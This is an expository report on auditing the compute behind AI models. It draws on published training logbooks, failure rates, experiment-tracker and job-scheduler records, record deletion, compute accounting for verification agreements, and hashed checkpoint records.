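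## Public training logbooks and failure reports

Training runs that last for weeks stop and restart many times, and a published compute total rarely shows how often. A few developers have published a logbook, the diary that engineers keep during a run, or a failure report that draws on one. These records are the best public evidence of how much training a team had to repeat or throw away. An auditor needs to know how many steps were lost before applying a counting rule, which determines whether those steps count toward the model's total.

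### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 A100 chips and released the logbook along with the model. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes about the model, the logbook is 114 pages long, and training lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and forced the team to replace more than 100 machines. In a manual restart, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team estimated that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of replaced machines, which assumes that each restart replaced one machine.

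Other restarts followed divergences, in which the prediction error climbed and did not recover. The engineers then lowered the learning rate and went back to a checkpoint at which the run's internal measurements still looked healthy. Such a rollback can discard far more than the steps since the last checkpoint, but the paper doesn't give the number or length of these rollbacks. The team also tried a simpler optimizer mid-run, found that progress soon stalled, and returned to the original one. The paper doesn't specify whether they also restored the earlier weights. If they did, the steps taken with the simpler optimizer are not part of the released model's lineage.

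Outside estimates of how much compute the run lost differ widely. *Gemini*, a paper about recovering from training failures (unrelated to Google's models), estimates that the run wasted about 178,000 GPU-hours. That is 12 percent of the 1.5 million GPU-hours that 992 GPUs provide in 63 days.

*OPT-175B* instead calculates how long the training should have taken. At the reported speed of 147 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the run's 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP would need 33 or 34 days. The page compares this with the 63 calendar days and with the 56 days that Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has given elsewhere. It concludes that the run was up 51.7 to 58.9 percent of the time, which would mean 550,000 to 720,000 GPU-hours were lost.

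The loss looks larger still under the formula 6ND. For the 300 billion tokens in OPT's training schedule, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 25 days at the same speed. The other 31 of the 56 days, or 55 percent, would then count as lost. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives a similar figure, 56 percent, for time wasted on failures.

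Much of the disagreement probably comes from the speed. Zhang and colleagues reached "up to" 147 trillion FLOP per second, so the average was presumably lower, and a slower run spends more of the elapsed time training and less broken down. The 12 percent figure would be right if the average was about 91 trillion. The 25-day calculation may also treat recomputation inconsistently. Recomputation to save memory would raise the 6ND figure by a third, to 4.2 × 10²³, close to the reported total. If the speed of 147 trillion also includes recomputation, the calculation divides a count that excludes it by a speed that includes it.

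The logbook's entries could narrow this range, but someone would have to extract the start times, stop times and step numbers from its 114 pages of notes.

### How often runs fail

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports a smoother run, with one or two GPU failures a week on a cluster of 384 GPUs over about three and a half months in 2022. The program saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of training on average. Over the whole run, these losses came to between 9,000 and 17,000 GPU-hours, less than 2 percent of the total.

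Training also stopped several times for five to ten hours, sometimes because a software bug left the program waiting forever and sometimes because disks were full. Each stop left the cluster idle for 1,900 to 3,800 GPU-hours. The article doesn't count these stops, so an outsider has to look for them in the daily chronicles that BigScience, the workshop that built BLOOM, published with its error curves.

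*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives counts of training interruptions rather than a diary. Pretraining of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model was interrupted 466 times over the 54 days covered. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for maintenance or changes to the settings or data. Meta attributes about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

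Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions to Llama 3* lists the causes of 419 interruptions on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, the chips' main memory 72, network switches and cables 35, the chips' internal memory 19 and their system processors 17. The article gives the 148 as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 percent. The four GPU causes also add up to 256, while Meta's figure of 58.7 percent for all GPU problems would make the total 246. Either the count or the percentages must be wrong, and only the underlying list of incidents could show which.

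To compare clusters of different sizes, an auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours between failures:

| Training jobs | Chips | Reported failures | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 restarts in 63 days | 14,300 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 a week | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 50,700 |
| Other Meta jobs | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 |

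The last row comes from *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through interruptions. It also gives 2.7 hours between failures for Llama 3, but the 419 unexpected interruptions were 3.1 hours apart on average. Dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions gives 2.8 hours, so the 2.7-hour figure may count planned stops as failures.

The rates differ by a factor of more than six, even between clusters run by Meta. New machines, different software and different definitions of a failure could all contribute. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which is close to Llama 3's rate but lower than OPT's.

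An auditor can still use these rates to check whether a log is plausible. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 2,048 chips for about 54 days, or 2.65 million chip-hours. It would have had about 52 failures at Llama 3's rate and about 330 at the rate of Meta's smaller jobs. A log of a run that size could plausibly show 40 restarts, but would need an explanation if it showed none.

### Compute lost to crashes

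Besides forcing the chips to redo steps, a crash leaves them idle while the team or its software finds the fault, replaces the machine and reloads the weights. A crash is about equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. For a run with f failures per hour, a checkpoint interval of c hours and a restart time of r hours:

share of time lost = f × (c/2 + r)

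The formula works when crashes are much further apart than checkpoints. Meta reports neither the checkpoint interval nor the restart time for Llama 3. If both were 10 minutes, training lost an average of 15 minutes to each unexpected interruption and 105 hours to all 419, or 8.1 percent of the 54 days. The 47 planned stops add another 0.6 percent if the program saved a checkpoint just before each one and lost only the restart time.

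This agrees with Meta's report that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time was effective training time, but it is weak evidence for the assumed values because other combinations would fit just as well. A loss of under 10 percent does mean that each unexpected interruption took an average of at most 18.6 minutes. This rules out hourly checkpoints, which would lose an average of 30 minutes of training per interruption, before counting the restart.

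The 105 hours correspond to 1.7 million GPU-hours, but the chips were idle for two-thirds of that time. The other 570,000 or so GPU-hours, slightly under 3 percent of the time the chips spent training, went into steps that later had to be repeated. A count in FLOP would therefore show a much smaller loss than a count in GPU-hours. Meta's report does not separate repeated steps from idle time, so its 90 percent can't be divided this way. That figure also covers only part of the run. *The Yield Rate of Large Training Clusters* (Costello, 2025) estimates that the full pretraining needed about 65 days of computing, which would take 72 days at 90 percent effectiveness.

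Engineers can reduce the loss by saving checkpoints more often, although each save takes some time. LLM360, a group that publishes complete records of its models, saved 360 checkpoints while training K2, a model with 65 billion weights. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, each crash lost on average 1/720 of the run, so ten crashes would lose 1.4 percent. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, but calculating the total loss requires the number of crashes.

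K2's team also kept four spare machines ready, each with eight chips. These 32 spare chips equal 7 percent of the number in training. BLOOM's cluster also had 32 spare chips. If a developer reserves spares for the whole run, a total of reserved GPU-hours should include them, even though they may do no training.

If a log includes step numbers, repeated steps can be counted directly, without the formula. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) took each training job's start and end times and its first and last steps from the logs of two clusters. If a job starts at an earlier step than the previous job reached, the chips repeat the steps in between. Adding these up gives the repeated steps for the whole run, including those from deliberate rollbacks, which the formula misses. The logs showed that one model's training lost a lot of progress. A month later,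 the team trained a model with 123 billion weights, saving checkpoints more often and letting jobs store their progress before a planned stop, and lost much less.

### Runs that teams abandon

Crashes waste compute at a fairly steady rate, and a long run has enough of them to make the average meaningful. Abandoned runs are rarer but can waste far more at once. For example, SmolLM3's training restarted from scratch after about a trillion tokens because of a bug in the starting weights.

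Hugging Face reports an expected speed of 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second. This must be the speed per GPU, because at that speed a whole cluster would take more than two years to process a trillion tokens, and the team took about two days. On 384 GPUs, the abandoned attempt therefore used roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. If each crash lost 15 minutes of work, the cluster would have to crash about 210 times to lose as much. At Llama 3's failure rate, that many crashes would take more than three years.

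The published account also shows how much restart time can vary within one project. Each machine held its own copy of the 24-terabyte dataset. After a failure, the replacement machine needed an hour and a half to copy the data from a healthy one, which would leave the cluster idle for 576 GPU-hours. The team avoided this delay by keeping a spare machine with the data already loaded. While it was not needed, the spare ran tests and small development jobs, so its hours were partly development compute.

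An outsider can estimate the number of abandoned tokens to within perhaps 10 percent, because the account gives the attempt's endpoint only as "around" a trillion. It doesn't give exact dates, the checkpoint interval or the number of machine failures in the following month. It also omits the size of the first failed launches and of the test runs the team used to find the bug.

Before BLOOM, BigScience engineers spent several months trying to train a model with 104 billion weights, which Hugging Face calls "a complete failure". The error kept diverging, partly because the number format they used could not represent large values. For BLOOM, they changed the format and added a layer that had made the failed model more stable. None of the failed model's weights went into BLOOM, and a log that covered only BLOOM's own crashes would omit those months of training.

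### Reconstructing Marin 32B

The most detailed recent record comes from Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as it runs them. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter base model lists several mistakes made during training by step number.

The prediction error was spiky from the start and became unmanageable at about step 80,000. Two attempts to rescue the run from that checkpoint failed, one with a rebuilt optimizer state and the other with a different optimizer. The team then added a normalization step to the model's attention mechanism, loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the new architecture, and trained without spikes to step 160,000.

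The team then ran a cooldown, a phase in which the learning rate falls and the data usually improves. This first cooldown, Bison, ran for 32,000 steps. Its results on a mathematics test were strangely poor, and the team discovered that the training data contained questions from the test and that its method of shuffling the data was inadequate. The team fixed both problems, returned to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown, Mantis, which produced the released weights.

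At the usual batch size, each step processes 33.6 million tokens. The following table uses the retrospective's figures where they exist and estimates the rest:

| Part of the run | Steps | Tokens (trillions) | In the released weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original architecture | 0 to 80,000 | 2.68 | Yes |
| Rescue attempts | From 80,000 | 0.02 to 0.34 | No |
| Changed architecture | 80,000 to 160,000 | 2.68 | Yes |
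| Bison cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.07 | No |
| Mantis cooldown | 160,000 to 192,000 | 1.07 | Yes |
| Steps repeated after interruptions | Unknown | 0 to 0.24 | No |
| Total | | 7.5 to 8.1 | |

The length of the two rescue attempts is uncertain because the retrospective gives inconsistent figures. It lists them as about 2,000 steps and 0.02 trillion tokens, but 2,000 steps would use 0.07 trillion. Elsewhere it describes them as short runs of a few thousand steps. The upper estimate allows 5,000 steps for each attempt.

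The range for repeated steps is an assumption, and its upper end of 3 percent comes from the Llama 3 calculation. Marin started on preemptible chips, which the cloud provider can take back at any time. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery as "nearly automatic" but does not count the interruptions.

The formula 6ND gives 1.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 6.44 trillion tokens behind the released weights, and between 1.45 and 1.55 × 10²⁴ for everything in the table. The total is uncertain by about 4 percent in either direction, and the discarded part, 1.1 to 1.6 trillion tokens, by about 20 percent. Multiplying the final step number, 192,000, by the batch size would leave out all of the discarded tokens.

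One of Marin's safeguards makes some steps hard to classify as surviving or lost. The team set the program to skip any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. The chips still process the batch, but the weights don't change, so strictly speaking the step is not an ancestor of the final model. The retrospective does not say how many steps were skipped, but if update sizes followed a bell curve, it would be about 2 percent of those run while the safeguard was on.

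The table can't be converted into chip-hours without more information, because the run moved between three sets of chips and the retrospective gives the step at which each move happened but not the hours spent on each set. Marin's model card may lead to better figures, since it links each phase, including the abandoned ones, to a public discussion page and to the phase's measurements.

The estimate also excludes experiments outside the main run. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these experiments, such as tests of tokenizers and learning-rate schedules, to their discussions and conclusions. As its title indicates, the list is a selection, so adding up the compute used by the listed experiments would give only a minimum for development compute.

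### Logbooks as evidence

Marin's team disclosed that it had accidentally trained on test questions and had switched off a safeguard by mistake for a few thousand steps. It also blamed its own "hubris" for not using the better architecture from the start. A developer who wanted to look efficient would have left out these admissions, so there is good reason to believe them. There is similar reason to believe BigScience, which let outsiders follow the logs of its failing 104-billion-parameter model as well as BLOOM's. But a team that reports some failures may not have reported them all.

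The timing of a record also matters. BigScience copied its training logs to a public site every hour, so anyone who saved a copy could detect later changes. A retrospective depends more on memory and on what seemed important afterwards. Marin warns that the retrospective on its earlier 8-billion-weight model was written after the run and may contain minor inaccuracies. Pharmaceutical laboratories, by contrast, must record work as they do it.

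Summaries written for publication tend to describe the run that worked. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that all three models in the Trinity family finished training "with zero loss spikes", and includes an unsmoothed error curve for the largest. Slides from a 2026 talk about the same model, *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026), mention "random expert collapse" and "random grad norm spikes", followed by "one golden goose run". Both accounts can be true, because the report covers the completed runs and a spike in the size of the updates does not always produce a spike in the error. But the slides suggest that there were troubled attempts before the successful one, and an auditor could not estimate their compute from the error curve or the slides' brief remarks.

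Even a report that discloses failures may give training times that hide how much time was lost. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, gives "effective" pretraining times of 36 days for the smallest model and 49 for the next. It says failures "slightly increased" the real time but doesn't give that time. After each error, someone had to submit a new job by hand, and once the cluster had opened to other users, that job waited in a queue. Waiting in the queue lengthens the project without using GPUs, so even the real time would not be enough to calculate GPU-hours.

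Publishing a logbook is voluntary, and developers who do it invite criticism that others avoid. Costello estimates that only about 3 percent of Meta's chip time went into released models, though he had to guess a good deal, including how many chips Meta had available for training. He regrets singling out Meta, which he considers the most open of the large laboratories, and says its openness makes the estimate easier. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* points out that experiments can take ten times the resources of the final training, and that most companies leave them out. Outsiders have much less to calculate with when a company publishes nothing about its failed runs.

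Small projects can come closer to a full account. In *rig training logs*, the developer honglu2875 published measurements from 342 runs across twelve studies, with the error and learning rate at every step. The collection is meant to include every pretraining run in the project, and its documentation has a section on two missing runs.

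## Tracing a released model through experiment trackers and job schedulers

An auditor with access to a developer's systems can trace a model's weights back through the experiment tracker and look up each run's GPU-hours in the job scheduler, without having to rely on what the developer's engineers chose to write in a logbook.

### What an experiment tracker stores

Two common trackers are MLflow, which is open source, and Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial service. MLflow treats each execution of a training script as a run and records its start and end times, settings, measurements and output files. If the script logs checkpoints, MLflow gives each one its own identifier and links it to the run that produced it.

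According to W&B's *Overview*, W&B also automatically records the script's printed output and chip utilization, which it reads from an NVIDIA tool. That tool measures the share of time a chip was doing any work, which is not the utilization that the hardware-based estimate needs.

The code version is less certain to be recorded. According to the same page, W&B logs the git commit, which identifies the exact version of the code, only if users turn on a setting. W&B's *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes this logging as automatic if the script runs inside a git folder. An auditor should check that the field is filled in.

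W&B can draw a lineage graph of runs and artifacts, its term for files such as datasets and checkpoints. But W&B's *Explore and traverse an artifact graph* explains that an arrow connects a file to a run only if the script declares the file as an input or output of that run. If the script loads a checkpoint directly from disk, the graph shows the run with no parent.

The same structure appears in PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 general vocabulary for describing where things came from. Its main terms are entity, a thing such as a checkpoint; activity, something that happens over time, such as a run; and agent, whoever is responsible for the activity. An activity can "use" one entity and "generate" another, but the claim that the second was derived from the first is separate.

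A reinforcement-learning run may load one model to train, another to score the answers and a third for comparison. A tracker can list all three as inputs, but only the first is an ancestor of the new weights. To count compute, an auditor needs to know what the run did with each input, which an unlabeled arrow in a lineage graph doesn't show.

Trackers also record branching. W&B's *Fork a run* describes how a user can start a new run from a chosen step of an old one. Forking copies the history of measurements but does not load any weights, and W&B's own example forks a run that only logs numbers and trains no model. A fork is a good hint about ancestry, but the auditor still has to find the checkpoint that the new run loaded.

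Rewinding, a preview feature in W&B, cuts a run's history back to an earlier step and continues under the same identifier. The original history moves to an archived run, which users can reach through the "Forked From" field. If a team rewinds a run after a rollback, the main chart shows one unbroken curve, and anyone who adds up only the visible history will miss the discarded steps. If the team neither forks nor rewinds, W&B may not log the repeated steps a second time, because it can't write to a step that has already passed.

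### What a scheduler stores

Slurm is a widely used open-source scheduler maintained by SchedMD. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that administrators can configure Slurm to record every job. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays these records, lists their fields, including the job's number and name, the user, the account, the machines, the start and end times, how the job ended, and, if a machine failure killed it, which machine failed. An account here is a label for a group or project, which the operator can use for billing.

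Slurm's job records have no field for the model. The most useful link to the tracker would be the run's identifier, which might appear in the job's script or environment settings, but Slurm keeps these only if an administrator has turned on the option. Otherwise, the auditor has to match the job's working directory, machine names and times against the tracker's entries.

The default query can also badly understate the hours because it shows only the current user's jobs on the current cluster since midnight. Even a wider search shows only the latest record of a job that was requeued and restarted under the same number. Suppose a run uses 500,000 GPU-hours on 1,024 chips over about 20 days. At Llama 3's failure rate, it would crash about ten times and leave 11 records averaging 45,000 GPU-hours each. The default query would show only one of them. An auditor has to request the duplicate records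 explicitly, and should either run the query independently or watch the developer run it.

### Following the weights back

In this invented example, a developer releases a model and gives an auditor access to its experiment tracker and job scheduler. All figures in the example are in thousands of GPU-hours.

The auditor first computes the released file's hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and looks for it in the tracker. Some trackers already store hashes. Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation* describes an open-source tracker that keeps a SHA-256 hash for each local file. For files in some online stores, the tracker instead keeps the store's own tag, which may not be a hash of the whole file.

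The released file often won't match any checkpoint, because developers tend to convert weights to another format or a lower precision before releasing them. The auditor then has to repeat the conversion on the checkpoint the developer names and compare the result with the released file.

In this case, the released weights match the last checkpoint of run E, a post-training run that used 20. W&B's *How can I find the artifacts logged or consumed by a run* explains how a program can trace a file to its run. Runs C and D used 30 each, and run E started from an average of their final checkpoints. The averaging may not appear in the tracker, but the auditor can repeat it with little compute and check that the result is the file that E loaded.

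Runs C and D both branched from the end of run B, which used 500 units of compute. The auditor therefore reaches B through both runs but counts its compute only once. B had resumed run A from a checkpoint saved after A had used 120 units, although A went on to use 180 before the team abandoned its last stretch. A started from random weights, so there is no earlier run to trace.

Next, the auditor matches each run to its jobs and multiplies the chips in each job by the hours it ran. The auditor needs to split run A at the checkpoint that run B loaded. The tracker shows when A reached that step, and the scheduler shows the hours before and after it. Splitting the hours in proportion to the steps would be less exact because training speed varies.

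Last, the auditor compares the runs with everything that the project's account consumed, which is 800:

| Item | Scheduler hours | In the released weights | Outside the released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Run B | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Run C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Run D | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Run E | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All matched jobs | 760 | 700 | 60 |
| Jobs that match no run | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
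| Project account | 800 | | |

The model's ancestral compute is 700, if the records are accurate. The remaining 40 probably came from jobs that produced no ancestors of the model, because the records already link the random initial weights to the release without a gap. Some or all of that 40 could still count under the European Commission's rule if those jobs generated private training data, which would raise the total to as much as 740.

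The account's total is also suspicious because it is only 1.14 times the ancestral compute, while the projects that researchers have measured range from 1.5 to more than 25 times. The five runs include no ablations or sweeps, and 40 would cover few of them. The developer most likely ran its experiments under another account, and the auditor should ask which one.

### The hours that match no run

Debugging is the most innocent explanation for the missing 40,000 GPU-hours. Engineers often reserve machines to reproduce a crash or test a change, and have no reason to log the results. A five-hour session on 64 GPUs uses 320 GPU-hours, so 125 such sessions would account for the whole gap. If debugging is the explanation, the unmatched jobs should be short and numerous. A single unmatched job that held 1,024 GPUs for 39 hours would use about the same amount but look much more like training.

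Trackers let users change a run's displayed name, but its identifier stays the same, so renaming a run causes problems only for an auditor who matches runs by name. W&B, for example, provides an immutable run identifier.

Shared accounts are harder to resolve. If the 800 also covers work on a second model, the auditor needs that model's runs too. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell the second model's jobs from missing ones. The labels can also change later. A copy of Slurm's administration manual hosted by RPTU, a German university, states that an account's coordinator can reassign its jobs to other accounts. It also lists the job fields that can be modified later, including the recorded resources. An auditor should therefore ask for a copy of each month's records made soon after the month ended, and compare it with the current version.

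Experiments launched by AI agents could make all of these gaps larger. An agent that ran 5,000 one-hour trials on eight chips each would use 40,000 GPU-hours, and its jobs might all carry the name of the person or service account that started it. No engineer would remember or have notes on the individual trials. Agents can also delete runs. PolicyLayer's *delete_run* (PolicyLayer sells controls for such tools) describes a function they use to do this in MLflow, typically to clean up. Developers could fix much of this by requiring each agent to write its own identifier into every job and run it starts, and by preventing it from deleting those records.

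### What users can delete

W&B users can select runs with a search pattern and delete them together, according to W&B's *Delete runs*. They can restore the runs within seven days, according to W&B's *How can I recover deleted runs*. If they also deleted the associated artifacts, which may include checkpoints, those artifacts cannot be recovered even if the run is restored.

W&B returns an error if anyone tries to reuse a deleted run's identifier. An auditor who finds an unfamiliar identifier in a job script or a checkpoint's settings can therefore try to reuse it to confirm that the run once existed. This doesn't help with identifiers the auditor has never seen. The training machines may also still hold a copy of the deleted run's data, because W&B saves it there before sending it to the server.

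W&B's audit log records who deleted runs, in which project and when. But W&B's *Audit logging* lists no field for the run's identifier, and deleting a batch of runs counts as one action. The log does not record when runs are created, so an auditor can't subtract deletions from creations to find how many runs should be left. On W&B's shared cloud service, only Enterprise customers get audit logs, and W&B does not collect them for open or public projects.

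W&B leaves long-term storage of these logs to the customer. Customers subject to the US health privacy law HIPAA must keep them for at least six years in a place where nobody can alter or delete them early, but no comparable requirement appears for training records.

MLflow deletes runs in two stages. The first hides a run from ordinary searches but keeps it recoverable. Databricks' *Delete Runs* documents a command that hides all of an experiment's runs created before a chosen time. A second command permanently removes hidden runs. The blogger claudia found that when this command was given a list of particular runs, it also removed every other run already marked as deleted. It can also leave the runs' files in storage if the user doesn't specify their location. A routine cleanup could therefore destroy records by accident and leave checkpoints that no longer belong to any run.

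Deleting a run from the tracker does not reduce the scheduler's total. If the developer in the example deleted run D, the traceable ancestral compute would fall from 700 to 670, but the unmatched hours would rise from 40 to 70. The auditor would also find that E's starting weights could not be made from C alone. To hide D's hours completely, the developer would have to alter the scheduler's records too.

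Slurm never removes job records by default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*. If an administrator sets a time limit, Slurm deletes older records, and it archives them first only if archiving is also turned on. The default archive location is the system's temporary directory, a poor place to keep evidence. Slurm stores total usage separately from individual job records, so an account's total can survive after its job records are gone. An auditor would then know how much compute the account had used but could not assign any of it to specific runs.

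Time limits like this are common. Edmon (2022), in *SlurmDB Archive settings?*, posted the settings of a Harvard cluster that archives its records and removes them from the live database after six months. Kyutai took nine months to build Moshi, so under those settings the job records from the first three months would have been removed from the live database before the project ended, and the compute count would depend on the archive.

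An auditor can also check job numbers for gaps. Slurm assigns them in sequence until it reaches a maximum and starts again, so on a cluster with one user, missing numbers would suggest missing records. On a shared cluster, the auditor would need the other customers' job numbers to tell missing records from those customers' jobs.

### Who holds the records

The developer holds most of these records. MLflow writes to a directory on the local machine unless someone sets up a server. W&B customers can use its cloud or run the software on their own servers. A copy in W&B's cloud is somewhat better evidence because an outside company could confirm when the data arrived, but the customer can still delete runs from it.

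CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers, completed its purchase of Weights & Biases in May 2025. If a developer trains on CoreWeave's machines and uses the hosted Weights & Biases tracker, CoreWeave holds both the usage records and the run histories. It would be well placed to compare them, but the two records would no longer come from independent companies, and CoreWeave has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

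OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would buy Neptune, an experiment tracker it already used. The deal puts the tracker under the control of the company an auditor would be checking. Neptune also planned to end its service for outside customers, so records of their older models may survive only if the customers exported them.

Teams often keep large files outside the tracker, which creates a separate custody problem. The handbook *Reproducing W&B Runs*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, advises researchers to log large datasets by reference, which stores only details such as the path and a checksum (a hash used to detect changes). The tracker can then show that a file once existed, but whoever runs the storage decides whether to keep it. If a developer hashes and signs any of these records when creating them, later changes are easier to detect.

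### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even perfectly preserved internal records aren't proof that nothing is missing. Suppose the developer in the example had trained another branch for 300,000 GPU-hours on a rented cluster, discarded it and never mentioned it. Every check would still pass. The hashes would match, the trail would reach random weights, and 760 and 40 would still add up to 800. The developer could also have trained run A's starting weights on the rented cluster and logged them as random, which would make the ancestral figure wrong too.

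*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates checking that the declared uses of chips are accurate and comply with the rules from checking that nobody made large undeclared uses of the known clusters and that there are no hidden clusters. Tracing a model through its records helps only with the first check.

Compute accounting is a proposed way to detect undeclared uses of known clusters. The inspector measures how much computation a whole cluster did and subtracts every declared use that has passed verification. If little is left, the cluster could not have hosted a large secret run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same argument, with a data center keeping a registry of its chips' activities to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

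Unlike the comparison in the example, this starts from the cluster. Moving a job to another account would not help a developer hide it, because that account's hours also need an explanation. The inspector also does not rely on the developer's scheduler for the total. Electricity meters on each server could show when chips were active, and cameras and tamper-evident packaging could protect the meters.

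Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the subtraction. The simplest converts declared training into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The result depends heavily on the utilization the inspector assumes. Suppose the example's chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and ran at 40 percent of it. The 760,000 matched GPU-hours then amount to 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who thinks a competent team would reach 50 percent will accept only 608,000 hours as explained, and the unexplained hours will rise from 40,000 to 192,000 even though the records are the same.

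Assuming 40 percent is risky in the other direction. If the developer secretly reached 50 percent, it could finish the declared work in 608,000 hours and use the other 152,000 for about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP of undeclared work without creating a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer high estimates, and suggest helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

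The second method estimates operations from the electricity that the chips draw. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. The estimate also includes operations that are repeated to save memory, so the inspector has to limit how much recomputation a developer may do. Banning recomputation would make training substantially less efficient.

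In the third method, the inspector compares each job's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. A developer might defeat this by compressing a job into fewer hours while imitating its normal pattern, but it is not yet known whether that is practical.

All three methods need proof that the declared work took place, because otherwise a developer could invent runs to account for hours it used secretly. An inspector could re-run random segments of training on trusted machines, but Scher and Thiergart call such machines "a tall order" between rival states. Developers would also have to submit their weights, data and code, which are their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose secure hardware that releases only the result of a check, but they think much of the technology isn't ready. They also warn that verification could slow innovation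 and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

A fixed percentage tolerance is also too loose for large clusters. A cluster of 20,000 chips provides 175 million GPU-hours a year. If an inspector accounts for 95 percent of them, the remaining 8.8 million could still supply 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, which exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In the example, the unexplained 5 percent was only 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. An inspector should therefore set the tolerance in FLOP, based on the smallest run that matters, even though this will be a tiny percentage of the total on the largest clusters.

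Compute accounting also covers only the clusters the inspector knows about. To find others, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory onward, setting up whistleblower programs, and interviewing staff.

Specialized hardware could eventually replace some of this work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip. These monitoring processors could combine their measurements into a signed statement that a model used less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. The design still has unsolved technical problems, and early versions may have to compromise on security.

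These proposals assume that a state is determined to cheat. An auditor of a single company could start with a simpler version by getting the total chip-hours directly from the cloud company and asking the developer to explain all of them, not only those under the model's account. If the developer owns its machines, the auditor would need meter readings or a chip inventory instead, because the scheduler's total would come from the developer itself.

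## Hashed and signed checkpoint records

An auditor who traces a model's ancestry through its checkpoints will usually find that developers have deleted most of the files to save space. Often only a list of names and step numbers remains, which the developer could edit at any time. Hashes and signatures help with both problems, because a developer can store the hash of a deleted checkpoint in very little space, and an auditor can later test whether anyone has changed the records.

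### What a checkpoint contains

A full checkpoint holds everything the training program needs to continue as if it had never stopped:

| Part | Use in training | Bearing on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Their number is N in the formula 6ND |
| Optimizer state | Running averages for the update rule | None directly |
| Step count | Sets the learning rate and the end of the run | Times the batch size, it gives the tokens on the surviving path |
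| Position in the data | Shows which text comes next | A second count of the tokens |
| Random state | Continues the shuffling and other random choices | None directly, but an auditor needs it to repeat the steps |

None of these parts shows how many chips the run used, how many hours it took or which checkpoint it started from. To attribute compute, the developer has to write a short record for each checkpoint containing the file's hash, the hash of the parent checkpoint's record, the job identifiers and the GPU-hours used since the parent.

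A checkpoint commonly stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight the chips calculate with, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages. A model with 400 billion parameters then needs 5.6 terabytes per checkpoint, seven times the size of its released weights at 2 bytes each. If training lasted 54 days and saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, the 7,776 checkpoints would fill about 43,500 terabytes. The developer needs only the latest few for crash recovery and some older ones for rollbacks and branches, so it deletes the rest. The hashes of all 7,776 would fit in 250 kilobytes.

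### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. But to check a hash, the auditor needs the exact file, and retraining often won't reproduce it because GPU calculations can vary slightly. If a checkpoint has been deleted, its hash still fixes its place in the sequence, but the auditor may have no file to check the hash against.

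A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer combines the hash with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. But the signer can still write any date on the record. To get a trusted timestamp, the signer sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both without receiving the file. The timestamp proves that the record existed by then, though it could be much older.

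A public log can serve a similar purpose. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, logs the identity behind each signature. Anyone can search the log, and nobody is supposed to be able to remove an entry.

A Merkle tree reduces many records to one hash. The developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left.

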